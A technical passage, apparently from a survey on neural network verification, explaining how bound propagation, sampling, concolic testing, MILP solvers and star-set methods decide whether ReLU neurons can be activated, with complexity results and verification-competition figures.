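The upper bound for n4 is therefore exactly 0, which is just low enough. The quarter below has the same bound by symmetry, and the two quarters on the left have a bound of −1.5. Together, these bounds prove that n4 cannot be covered. The proof uses four sets, as many as the exact method had after layer 1.

Splitting works well with two inputs, but halving every range produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number for invertible networks, in which no two inputs give the same output. Such a network maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the reachable set, so only the boundary needs to be analysed. For a small network with two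 inputs, Liang, Ren and colleagues proved a safety property with 400 pieces of the boundary instead of 10,000 pieces of the whole square. Ordinary ReLU networks are usually not invertible, because many inputs can turn the same neurons off.

A tool can also split on the state of a neuron, as the exact method does, or pass the few remaining neurons to a mixed-integer solver.

### Why errors accumulate

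Approximation error in one layer widens the ranges computed for the next. More of those ranges then cross zero, and each range that crosses zero needs another approximation.

We can see this by adding a neuron to a third layer of the example:

n6 = ReLU(n3 + n4 − 2.1)

The output of n3 is at most 2 and n4 is always 0, so the pre-activation of n6 is at most −0.1 and the neuron is uncoverable. Intervals allow n4 an output of up to 1.5, which gives an upper bound of 2 + 1.5 − 2.1 = 1.4. The triangle is more accurate, but it still allows n4 an output of up to 1/3 when n3 is 2, which gives an upper bound of about 0.23. Because neither method proves that n4 is always 0, neither proves that n6 is uncoverable. If a tool first proves n4 uncoverable by splitting the square, it can set n4 to zero and then prove n6 uncoverable too.

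Liang and colleagues call this accumulation the wrapping effect, which they note is stronger for larger input sets. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that, for networks that control robots, the computed sets become highly conservative as the networks grow, which limits these methods to controllers with hundreds of neurons. In a controller, errors also build up over time, because each output affects the next input. A coverage analysis passes through the network only once, so this limit may not apply. The later layers are still likely to have the most undecided neurons.

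### Reachable sets from samples

Another way to estimate a neuron's range is to run many random inputs and record the smallest and largest pre-activations. The sampled range always lies inside the true range, whereas guaranteed bounds contain it. Sampling can therefore prove that a neuron is coverable but not that it is uncoverable.

Statistics can still limit how often the neuron exceeds the sampled maximum. If we draw n inputs independently, then with confidence ψ at least a fraction R of all inputs stay at or below that maximum, provided that

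n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R)

A confidence of 99% and a fraction of 99.9% require 4,603 inputs. Marzari and colleagues use the formula for the minimum and maximum together, but 4,603 inputs then give a confidence of only about 94%, because the sample can fall short at either end of the range. For coverage, the maximum alone is usually enough.

If none of the 4,603 inputs activates a neuron, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs activate it, which is much weaker than proving it uncoverable. For example, if the bias of n4 were −1.999 instead of −2.5, about 0.025% of the square would activate n4, and 4,603 random inputs would all fail to activate it about 32% of the time.

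A guarantee that covers every neuron at once also requires a larger sample. Marzari and colleagues give a formula that divides the permitted errors among the neurons. With the same targets and 300 neurons, as in an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives about 3.1 million inputs. They draw a separate sample for each neuron, but by the union bound, a standard inequality, one shared sample of about this size would be enough.

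Their tool uses these sampled ranges instead of guaranteed ones in the formulas for linear bounds. The resulting bounds are tighter but only probabilistic. If the sampled range for n1 were −1.9 to 1.9, the upper line would give 1.95 at the input (1, 1), below the true output of 2. So when such a tool reports a neuron as inactive, this does not prove that the neuron cannot be covered.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate a reachable set for all of a network's outputs together. The networks they study label every pixel of an image and are too large for deterministic methods. They enclose a first sample of outputs in a convex shape, then run the network on a second sample of 8,000 inputs and measure how far those outputs fall outside the shape. They then enlarge the shape enough to allow for all but the largest of these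 distances. With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged shape contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way.

Applying this method to a hidden layer would give one guarantee for all its neurons. If the set's upper bound is at or below the threshold for 20 neurons, each new random test has at most a 0.1% chance of activating any of them, at the stated confidence. This low chance is a reason to stop random testing, but a tester who chooses inputs deliberately might still activate all 20. A coverage report based on such a set should call these neurons "rarely activated" and state the input distribution, the fraction and the confidence. The guarantee does not hold for inputs from a different distribution.

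More samples don't easily turn this into a guarantee about every input. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out that an estimate can miss a thin, distant part of the reachable set and still satisfy a bound on probability. They studied systems that change over time. In the worst case, the number of random samples needed to ensure that every point of the true set lies within r of the estimate grows in proportion to (1/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, halving r would multiply the number of samples by 32.

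*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network is safe. The method divides the input space into regions and looks for those where a safety condition provably always holds or always fails. The probabilities of these regions give the two bounds. If the condition were "n3 is on" and every input in the square were equally likely, both bounds would approach 37.5% as the regions became smaller.

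## Asking a solver about one neuron at a time

A tool can pick one neuron and use a solver to search for an input that activates it, instead of propagating a whole input set. If the search is posed as a satisfiability problem, the solver either finds values that meet a list of constraints, including "the pre-activation of n4 is above 0", or proves that none exist. The tool can also treat the search as an optimisation problem, using the solver to find the largest pre-activation over the input set and then comparing it with the threshold. Gokulanathan and colleagues used the satisfiability form for the ACAS Xu neurons that their random tests had never activated.

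### Concolic testing

Concolic testing comes from software testing, and its name joins "concrete" and "symbolic". A tool runs a program on an actual input, picks an execution path that the run did not take, writes the conditions for that path as constraints and has a solver look for an input that meets them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the method to neural networks, with activation patterns in the place of execution paths. Their tool, DeepConcolic, raises neuron coverage as follows:

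1. Run the tests in the suite and find the uncovered neuron that comes closest to activation, and the test on which it does so. A scaling factor for each layer makes the pre-activations comparable.
2. Fix every neuron in the earlier layers in the state it has on that test, on or off. The target's pre-activation is then a linear function of the input.
3. Require the target neuron to be on.
4. Solve an LP for the input that meets these constraints and lies closest to the original test.
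5. Add the new input to the suite if it is close enough to an input with a known label. Otherwise, or if the LP has no solution, try again until the time allowed for that neuron runs out.

Suppose the suite for the example network contains only (0, −1), which turns on only n2. We require a pre-activation of at least 0.1, because a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly 0 still outputs 0. n1 has no earlier neurons to fix, so the first LP finds the closest input with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.1, which is (0.55, −0.45). This input turns on both n1 and n2. If we keep both on, the pre-activation of n3 is 2·x2, and a second LP returns an input such as (0.55, 0.05). The two LPs raise coverage from 1/5 to 3/5.

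If the tool had targeted n3 directly from (0, −1), the LP would have had no solution, because with n1 off, the pre-activation of n3 is −n2, which is never positive. So an LP with no solution doesn't prove that a neuron can't be covered.

The same caution applies to n4. On the test (0, 1), n1 is on and n2 is off, so the constraints are

x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 2.5 > 0

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The last constraint needs a sum above 2.5 and the square allows at most 2, so the LP has no solution. This rules out activation of n4 under one pattern of layer 1. The LP also fails for the other three patterns, which occur on the tests (0, −1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0), and only the four failures together prove that n4 is uncoverable. The original suite of (0, 1) and (0, −1) would give the tool just two of these patterns to start from.

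Other criteria need different constraints. For a sign-sign pair, the tool flips both neurons and keeps the rest of the first neuron's layer as it was. Starting from (0, 1), flipping n2 and n3 requires n1 and n2 to be on and 2·x2 to be negative. The input (1, −0.5) satisfies these constraints. For neuron boundary coverage, the tool keeps the whole pattern and requires the pre-activation to be above the upper boundary or below the lower one.

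### Coverage compared with DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, starting each time from a single random image. They measured the distance between images in two ways, by the largest change to any pixel and by the number of changed pixels. The second measure isn't linear, so DeepConcolic replaces the LP with a global optimisation method. The three DeepXplore rows differ in how DeepXplore may alter an image.

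| Tool and setting | Neuron coverage, digits | Neuron coverage, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, largest pixel change | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, number of changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached more neurons in every case, but DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the time limit for the experiments was 12 hours. DeepXplore also optimizes for disagreement between networks, not only coverage. We therefore can't tell from these figures which tool would cover more neurons in the same time. The figures also don't show whether the last 2.4% of neurons in the digit classifier can't be covered or whether DeepConcolic never tried the right patterns.

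The two distance measures gave similar coverage on digits but differed in how many of the generated tests were adversarial examples, meaning that the network gave them a different label from the nearby original image. The share was 13.93% when distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel and 0.53% when it was measured by the number of changed pixels.

### One binary variable per ReLU

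A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can search all the patterns at once. It gives each ReLU a binary variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with pre-activation u, output v and known bounds L < 0 < U on u, the constraints are

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ u − L·(1 − z), v ≤ U·z, with z equal to 0 or 1

If z = 1, the third constraint becomes v ≤ u, so v = u and u cannot be negative. If z = 0, the fourth becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0 and u cannot be positive. This "big-M" encoding is the most widely used, according to Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*.

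To determine whether a neuron can be activated, the program maximises its pre-activation subject to these constraints for every neuron in the earlier layers. For n4, it maximises v1 + v2 − 2.5, where v1 and v2 are the outputs of n1 and n2, using the bounds L = −2 and U = 2 for both neurons.

Solvers usually work by branch and bound. They first let each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary LP. The constraints on each neuron then describe exactly the triangle from the previous section, so the LP gives the same upper bound for n4, 0.5, with both binary variables at 0.75. This bound is above zero, so the solver fixes one variable at a time:

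- With z1 = 0, the bound is −0.5. This rules out both patterns in which n1 is off.
- With z1 = 1, the bound is still 0.5, so the solver also fixes z2. The bound is −0.5 for either value of z2.

After five LPs, the solver has proved that the maximum is −0.5, so n4 is uncoverable. For n5, the first LP gives −0.2, so no branching is needed to prove that n5 is also uncoverable.

The tightness of L and U affects the running time but not the final answer. With needlessly wide bounds of −10 and 10, the first LP for n4 would give 8.5 instead of 0.5. Plate and colleagues compared interval bounds with LP bounds on 1,080 small networks. The LP bounds raised the share of neurons proved fixed in one state by an average of 5.5 percentage points and cut later optimisation times by about 43%. Plate and colleagues did not use MILPs to tighten the bounds, because earlier work had found that this takes more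 time than it saves. That objection is weaker for coverage, because the tester wants the exact maximum itself.

### Stably inactive neurons

Researchers had already solved this problem in order to compress neural networks. In *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019) used MILPs to find each neuron's largest and smallest pre-activation, then removed or merged neurons that never change state. At a threshold of 0, their stably inactive neurons can never be covered and their stably active neurons are always covered, except where the pre-activation reaches exactly zero.

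Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, counted such neurons in digit classifiers with two hidden layers, allowing every pixel to vary from 0 to 1. They trained 31 networks for each setting, some with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The "weak" penalty in the table improved accuracy, and the "strong" one is five times as large.

| Neurons per layer | Penalty | Accuracy | Stably inactive neurons (average) | Time per network |
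|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 96.7% | 0 of 50 | 28 s |
| 25 | weak | 97.2% | 4.2 of 50 | 29 s |
| 25 | strong | 95.8% | 10.8 of 50 | 28 s |
| 50 | none | 97.6% | 0 of 100 | 112 s |
| 50 | weak | 97.8% | 15.1 of 100 | 106 s |
| 50 | strong | 96.1% | 29.4 of 100 | 103 s |
| 100 | none | 98.0% | 0 of 200 | 385 s |
| 100 | weak | 98.1% | 29.7 of 200 | 456 s |
| 100 | strong | 97.1% | 61.6 of 200 | 421 s |

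In the networks trained without a penalty, every neuron is activated by at least one image in the pixel box, so NC-some is 100%. In the largest networks with the strong penalty, NC-some is only about 69%. These networks have 93.4 stably active neurons on average, so NC-every is about 47%. No set of test images from the box could therefore reach 80% coverage of these networks, while a single blank image would be enough to reach 40%.

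The solver rarely had to find a neuron's exact maximum pre-activation. It could stop as soon as its upper bound fell below zero, which proves the neuron stably inactive, or as soon as it found an input with a positive pre-activation, which proves the neuron can activate. The solver spent most of its time on the second hidden layer.

### Removing neurons without changing the function

A stably inactive neuron outputs 0 on every input the proof covers, so it adds nothing to the pre-activations in the next layer. Deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those inputs. In the example, we can delete n4 and n5 without changing the output anywhere in the square. Deleting them may change the output outside the square, since n4 outputs 0.5 at (1.5, 0).

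A stably active neuron always outputs its pre-activation, so it acts as a linear function. If its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other stably active neurons in the layer, its output is the same combination of their outputs plus a constant. The algorithm can then delete the neuron and adjust the weights and biases of the next layer to compensate. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the algorithm can remove the whole layer.

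In the small box from earlier sections, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, n1 and n2 are always on and n4 and n5 are always off. The five-neuron network therefore reduces to a single neuron, ReLU(2·x2). In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, all the compression came from deleting neurons that were always off.

A neuron can also be removed if its output is a nonzero constant, for example because all its incoming weights are zero. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) explains that removing the neuron is safe after adding the constant times each outgoing weight to the corresponding bias in the next layer.

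These steps are exact only if we have proved that the neurons are stable. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a task in which the main failure came from guessing that neurons were always on. In the example, if we assumed that n2 is always on in the full square, it would pass on −1 instead of 0 for the test input (0, 1), and the pre-activation of n3 would be 2 instead of 1.

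Some methods allow the network's function to change. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always off until they are always off, then removes them. These neurons are hard, but not impossible, for a tester to cover.

### One program for all the neurons

Solving a separate MILP for each neuron repeats much of the work, because the constraints for the earlier layers are the same every time. In 2021, Serra and colleagues replaced the separate programs with a single one that looks for an input showing as many new states as possible:

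maximise (number of neurons on for the first time) + (number of neurons off for the first time)

After each solution, the algorithm removes the newly observed states from the objective and continues. When the objective's maximum is 0, every neuron that has never been observed on is stably inactive, and every neuron that has never been observed off is stably active. A network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds, and in practice a single solver call can handle all of them. To save time, the algorithm first runs the training data through the network and removes the states that occur there.

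If only coverage matters, we can drop the second term. Each round then returns the test that activates the most uncovered neurons. In the example, the first round could return (1, 0.5), which turns on n1, n2 and n3 together. The second round finds no input that activates n4 or n5, which completes the analysis with one test and two MILPs. (The encoding allows z = 1 at a pre-activation of exactly 0, so a coverage tool should also require an output slightly above the threshold.)

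On digit classifiers with two hidden layers, the new algorithm was faster than the old one by a median factor of 77 with 100 neurons per layer, 153 with 200 and 193 with 400. Serra and colleagues could also analyse networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, although some runs reached the three-hour limit. They could remove around 20% of the neurons from sufficiently large digit classifiers that were trained with a penalty and were as accurate as those trained without one.

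The solver spends most of its time proving that neurons are stable. It took about 4 seconds on digit classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons trained without a penalty, since they had no neurons to remove. With one moderate penalty, the average was around 1,000 seconds, and two of the five runs timed out.

Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the solver and treating a neuron as stable if it never changed state on the training data. This labelled about 32% of the neurons as stable in the digit classifiers, and about 41% and 42% in classifiers for two sets of colour photographs. Only about 1% of these neurons changed state on the test images. The guess is therefore good for ordinary images, but it does not prove that a neuron is stable for every input in the pixel box.

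Verification tools make similar compromises. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) removes neurons that it can prove inactive before it checks robustness, and notes that more than half of the neurons in common vision networks can be inactive. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses α-CROWN bounds for the same purpose, although they miss some inactive neurons. Solving an MILP would find them all, but the paper calls this generally impractical because it is almost as hard as verification itself.

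### Model checking of fixed-point code

These MILPs describe a network in real-number arithmetic. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) instead checked a network's code, including its rounding to a fixed number of binary digits, in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*. Their model checker translates the code and a property into a logical formula over bits, and a solver determines whether any input violates the property. In one example, a network's output is 2.745 in ordinary arithmetic but about 2.687 with six fractional bits, so the rounded version violates a requirement that the output be at least 2.7.

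They wrote four covering conditions related to sign-sign coverage as properties of this kind, each requiring a set of images to cover at least 80% of the neurons. The network, which recognised vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images, was tiny, with layer sizes of 25, 10, 4 and 5. The checker found that the 200 training images met none of the four requirements, taking 14 to 16 minutes for each. But the images were fixed, so running them through the code and counting would have given the same answer.

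In another experiment, the checker itself searched for an input that would raise coverage to at least 50% in a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. It found such an input for one of the four conditions and proved that none existed in the permitted range for the other three. These searches took 0.6 to 27 seconds with the checker's interval analysis switched on. Sena and colleagues could not check larger networks because the formulas exceeded the solvers' limits. The method avoids the rounding problem described earlier, but only for networks far smaller than those in the MILP studies.

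### Solvers and reachable sets compared

Deciding whether any input meets a coverage requirement is NP-complete, so any of the exact methods may run out of time. The results they have produced by then differ considerably.

| Method | Scope of one run | Result if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| LP, as in concolic testing | one neuron, one pattern | the tests found so far |
| MILP for one neuron | one neuron, all patterns | the best input found and an upper bound on the pre-activation |
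| One MILP for all neurons | all neurons, all patterns | the tests found so far, with the other neurons undecided |
| Exact star propagation | all neurons, all patterns | the tests found so far, and final verdicts for the layers already finished |

An MILP for a single neuron can skip many patterns at once, as it did for the two patterns with n1 off, while exact star propagation has to process every star that enters the neuron's layer. The MILP returns only a maximum and one input, but star propagation returns all the inputs that activate each neuron and all the patterns that occur, so a tester can work out combinatorial coverage without another search. A solver can also check a combination of neurons, for instance by requiring z1 = z2 = 1, but each combination needs its own query.

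Separate queries suit a network in which tests and approximate bounds have already settled most of the neurons. The queries can run in parallel, and one that is hard to solve doesn't affect the results of the others. The solver of Gokulanathan and colleagues timed out on 519 neurons, but its answers for the other 550 were still valid.

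## How the cost grows with width and depth

Running one more test takes a single pass through the network, but proving that no input activates a neuron can take exponentially longer. In exact star propagation, every ReLU neuron can split every star that reaches it into two. Tran and colleagues therefore give a worst case of 2^N stars for a network with N neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ stars.

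### Why coverability is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An activation pattern for the earlier layers can serve as the proof that some input activates a neuron, because one LP can check whether any input with that pattern activates the neuron. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

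In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found gaps in the proof. To show membership in NP, the proof used an input as the certificate without showing that the input could be written with few enough digits. It also relied on a component that was meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1 but also admitted every value in between.

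Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts and then showed that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true. The hidden layer has two kinds of neurons:

- Each variable x gets the neurons ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½). Their sum is ½ when x is 0 or 1, and smaller for any value in between.
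- Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "A or B or not C", this neuron is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The next layer adds up the outputs of the first kind and subtracts those of the second. With n variables, the total reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

This becomes a question about coverage if each clause has three different variables and a neuron in the second hidden layer computes the same total with a bias of ½ − n/2. If some choice of values satisfies the clauses, the neuron's largest pre-activation is ½. If none does, every corner of the input box makes at least one clause false, which lowers the total there by at least 1. Moving an input away from the corner can reduce that penalty, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much, so the pre-activation never exceeds −½. The neuron can be covered exactly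 when the clauses can be satisfied, so a fast test for coverability would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) similarly concludes that checking whether a neuron always stays in one state is NP-hard. It places an extra ReLU after a network's output, so the output becomes the new neuron's pre-activation.

Computing a neuron's exact largest pre-activation becomes hard in the second hidden layer. In the first, interval arithmetic is enough if the input set is a box, and one LP is enough if it is a general polytope. The ReLUs between layers cause the difficulty. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), an LP would be enough for a network of any depth if every activation function were the identity.

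No known type of short proof works for every uncoverable neuron. This is consistent with what Serra and colleagues found: their solver spent most of its time proving that neurons never change state. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze.

### Width, depth and the number of inputs

The figure of 2^N ignores geometry. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With d inputs, n such boundaries cut the input space into at most

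C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, although three neurons have 8 conceivable patterns. If the lines enclose a triangle, the missing pattern is the one on the wrong side of all three.

For a layer of 50 neurons, the number of inputs makes an enormous difference:

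| Inputs | Most regions from one layer of 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, so its first layer can produce at most 2,369,936 regions. This formula gives no reduction for a digit classifier with 784 inputs.

The second layer of an ACAS Xu network receives 50 numbers, and 50 boundaries in a space of 50 dimensions could produce all 2⁵⁰ patterns. But those 50 numbers depend on only five inputs. Within one region of the first layer, the dependence is linear, so the values form a piece with at most five dimensions. The second layer can therefore cut each piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones, and the same holds for every later layer. As Serra and Ramalingam (2018) explain in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, the bound for the whole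 network is the product of the bounds for its layers, with the dimension limited by the narrowest layer so far. For six layers this gives

2,369,936⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁸

instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. A coverage analysis can skip the splits in the last hidden layer, which lowers the bound to about 7.5 × 10³¹.

This bound grows faster with depth than with width. Doubling the width of one layer from 50 to 100 neurons raises it by a factor of about 33, to 79 million. Putting the additional 50 neurons in a second layer instead raises it to 5.6 trillion. In general, with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n^(h·d), which is polynomial in width but exponential in depth and the number of inputs.

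In some networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and a layer with the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − ½). Twice the first output minus four times the second rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x increases. Feeding this value into an identical layer doubles the number of regions, and each further layer doubles it again. Twenty such layers have 40 neurons and 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, while a single layer of 40 neurons with one input has at most 41. However, Serra and Ramalingam note that shallow networks can have more regions than deeper ones when the number of inputs is close to the number of neurons.

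In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) examined whether a better algorithm could avoid going through the regions. They asked whether a network's output is positive for at least one input. This is the coverage question for a neuron whose pre-activation is that output, with a threshold of 0 and no limits on the inputs. If the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed, going through the regions takes polynomial time, however wide the layers are. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

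They also proved that the exponent can't be improved much. The exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed. The proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. So no algorithm is likely to be fast on every deep network, but one may still be fast on the networks that people train.

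### Why the counts are smaller in practice

In the five-neuron example, the full square has only five regions. Several refinements bring the bound close to that number:

| Reasoning | Bound |
|---|---|
| Every neuron is on or off | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Two inputs, so 4 regions from layer 1 and at most 7 pieces of each | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| Fewer dimensions remain where neurons are off | 7 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 16 |
| n4 and n5 never switch | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
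| Actual number | 5 |

In the upper triangle, n2 is off and only n1 varies, so layer 2 receives a line segment. Three neurons can cut a segment into at most four pieces. In the left triangle, both neurons are off, so layer 2 receives a single point, which it cannot cut. Neurons that stay in one state don't cut anything. Together, these limits account for most of the gap. The final drop from 7 to 5 occurs because n3 doesn't switch in the upper and lower triangles, though in principle it could.

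Serra and Ramalingam derived a bound of this kind that uses the weights of a trained network. They tested it on digit classifiers with 22 neurons in two hidden layers, plus 10 output neurons that they also counted. The new bound closed 98.3% of the gap between an older bound and the true number of regions when the hidden layers had 21 neurons and 1 neuron, but none of it when each layer had 11. Bounds can therefore remain far too high even when they use the actual weights.

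Counting the stars directly gives much lower figures. Tran and colleagues got 421 stars for one ACAS Xu network and one safety property, but the input set was small. The property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft (Bak 2020, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*). Its limits on two angles exclude more than 99.98% of the possible pairs, which a coverage analysis of the network's whole operating range would have to include.

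Enlarging the input set allows more neurons to switch. In Lahav and Katz's experiments, about 89 of the 300 neurons were not proved fixed in the small boxes, compared with about 287 over the full ranges. Each small box is easier to analyse, but there are 32,768 of them.

Tran and colleagues ran into the same problem with digit images. For a classifier with five hidden layers and only 140 neurons, exact analysis worked when every pixel could move up or down by at most 0.0058 on a scale from 0 to 1, a range 0.0116 wide. With larger changes, the number of stars grew until the computer ran out of memory. A coverage analysis over the full pixel box would have to let each of the 784 pixels vary over the whole scale, a range about 86 times as wide as the one that worked.

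The region count depends on the number of dimensions in which the input set extends, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs. If only three pixels of an image may change, the count for the first layer is that of a network with three inputs. The image generator that Katz and colleagues placed in front of the taxiing network therefore helps by reducing this number, but its layers make the combined network deeper, which raises the bound again.

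### The cost of one layer

The approximate methods avoid exponential growth by keeping one set per layer. The table gives the work for a layer of w neurons that follows k other hidden layers of the same width. Here d is the number of dimensions of the input set, g is d plus the number of earlier neurons whose ranges crossed zero, and s is the number of stars that enter the layer. The multiplication counts are approximate and omit constant factors.

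| Method | Multiplications | LPs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | w² | none |
| Zonotopes | w²·g | none |
| Linear bounds with back-substitution | w³·k | none |
| Approximate stars | w²·g | up to 2w, each with g variables |
| Exact stars | s·w²·d | up to 2w per star, each with d variables |

Interval analysis takes little more computation than running a test. Zonotopes need one coefficient for each earlier approximation, and computing linear bounds requires going back through all the previous layers, so both methods take more computation for later layers than for the first ones. Over a whole network, the computation for linear bounds grows with the square of the depth and the cube of the width.

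For the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network with a box of inputs, approximate stars need up to 100 LPs, two for each neuron. If every earlier neuron crossed zero, each LP would have 255 variables and 760 constraints. The LPs for exact stars have only 5 variables and at most 260 constraints, but each star needs up to 100 of them, so 421 stars could need 42,100 LPs for this one layer.

On 17 ACAS Xu problems, Tran and colleagues measured times of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds for zonotopes and 5.5 to 13.8 seconds for approximate stars, both on one core. Their version of DeepPoly took about as long as approximate stars in most cases. However, it solved linear programs where the original tool uses back-substitution, so its times are weak evidence of the original's speed.

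These times grow slowly with the size of the network, but the bounds get looser. Plate and colleagues found that ranges from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers, LPs reduced the upper bounds in the last layer by a factor of roughly 100, but the bounds still grew exponentially with depth. Across all 1,080 networks, the LP ranges were a little over half as wide as the interval ranges.

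Plate and colleagues also rescaled the neurons as described in the section on coverage criteria, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Combining rescaling with LPs removed any clear sign of exponential growth. Rescaling makes mixed-integer programs easier to solve, but under interval arithmetic with a threshold of 0, it can't turn an undecided neuron into an uncoverable one. It multiplies both ends of the neuron's range by the same positive number, so a range that crossed zero still does.

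### Running times on the aircraft networks

Tran and colleagues compared exact stars with Reluplex, the solver that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. On the same 17 problems, exact stars were about 19 times faster on average. They took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes, while Reluplex took between 42 seconds and 100 minutes. All the networks have the same number of layers and neurons, so the times must vary widely because of the weights and the properties being verified.

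The comparison favors the star method, which ran on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel computing. On the one problem for which Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores, the star method took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653. The speed-up is still useful to anyone who has the cores, but it doesn't mean that the star method does less computation. The approximate star method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex on a single core, although it could not prove every property.

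Later tools reduced the amount of computation. Bak found that his program spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of data and, once he fixed that, solving LPs. The stored points and zonotopes described earlier removed many of those LPs. He also combined exact splitting with the triangle relaxation, since neither was always better. The resulting tool, nnenum, was one of six that attempted 186 ACAS Xu problems in the first verification competition in 2020. Three years earlier, such problems had taken from seconds to days, and some had remained unsolved.

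### The verification competition in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists thirteen tools from eleven teams. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, with no bonus for finishing faster, and loses 150 for each wrong one.

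| Place in 2026 | Tool | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, with splits on inputs or neurons |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | logical search combined with bounds |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, from approximate to exact |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets at several levels of precision |

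The winning tool computes quick bounds for many subproblems at once and splits only where a bound is too loose to settle the question, without listing all the regions. Bak's group built Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. nnenum placed low partly because a tool's total is the sum of its scores on each set of problems, and nnenum entered only about half of the sets.

The problems vary greatly in size:

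| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 1.9 minutes |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
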